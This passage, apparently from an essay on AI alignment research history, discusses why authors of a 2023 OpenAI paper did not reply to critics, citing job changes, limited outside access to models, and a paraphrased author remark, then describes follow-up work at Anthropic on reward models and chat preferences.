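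- Some authors had changed jobs. Izmailov had moved to other work by February 2024, and at least four of the twelve had left OpenAI by the end of May.
- Outsiders couldn't use OpenAI's models or its ChatGPT preference data. An author who had left the company would have had no way to run a new test in answer to a critic.
- The authors had given answers elsewhere. The recording of the February session has about 20,500 views, far more attention than a short comment thread is likely to get.

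None of these shows why any particular author didn't reply. The only direct statement from an author about not continuing the work appears in the November 2025 essay. The essayist notes that the method works poorly for reward modeling, then says they contacted one of the authors, who indicated that they hadn't been working on it because it sometimes doesn't work.

The remark is weak evidence for a technical explanation over an organizational one. It is a one-sentence paraphrase that leaves out who the author was and when they stopped. It is also about research, not replies to critics. A researcher could drop a method and still defend the paper, or continue the research without reading the threads.

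Leike and Kirchner, two of the paper's twelve authors, returned to the problem at Anthropic. Their work there included chat preferences, on which the 2023 methods had done worst. Wen and colleagues attributed their unsuccessful production trial to the strong model's weak initial preferences between responses. This at least partly answers the question about reward models that Burns had left open in February 2024.
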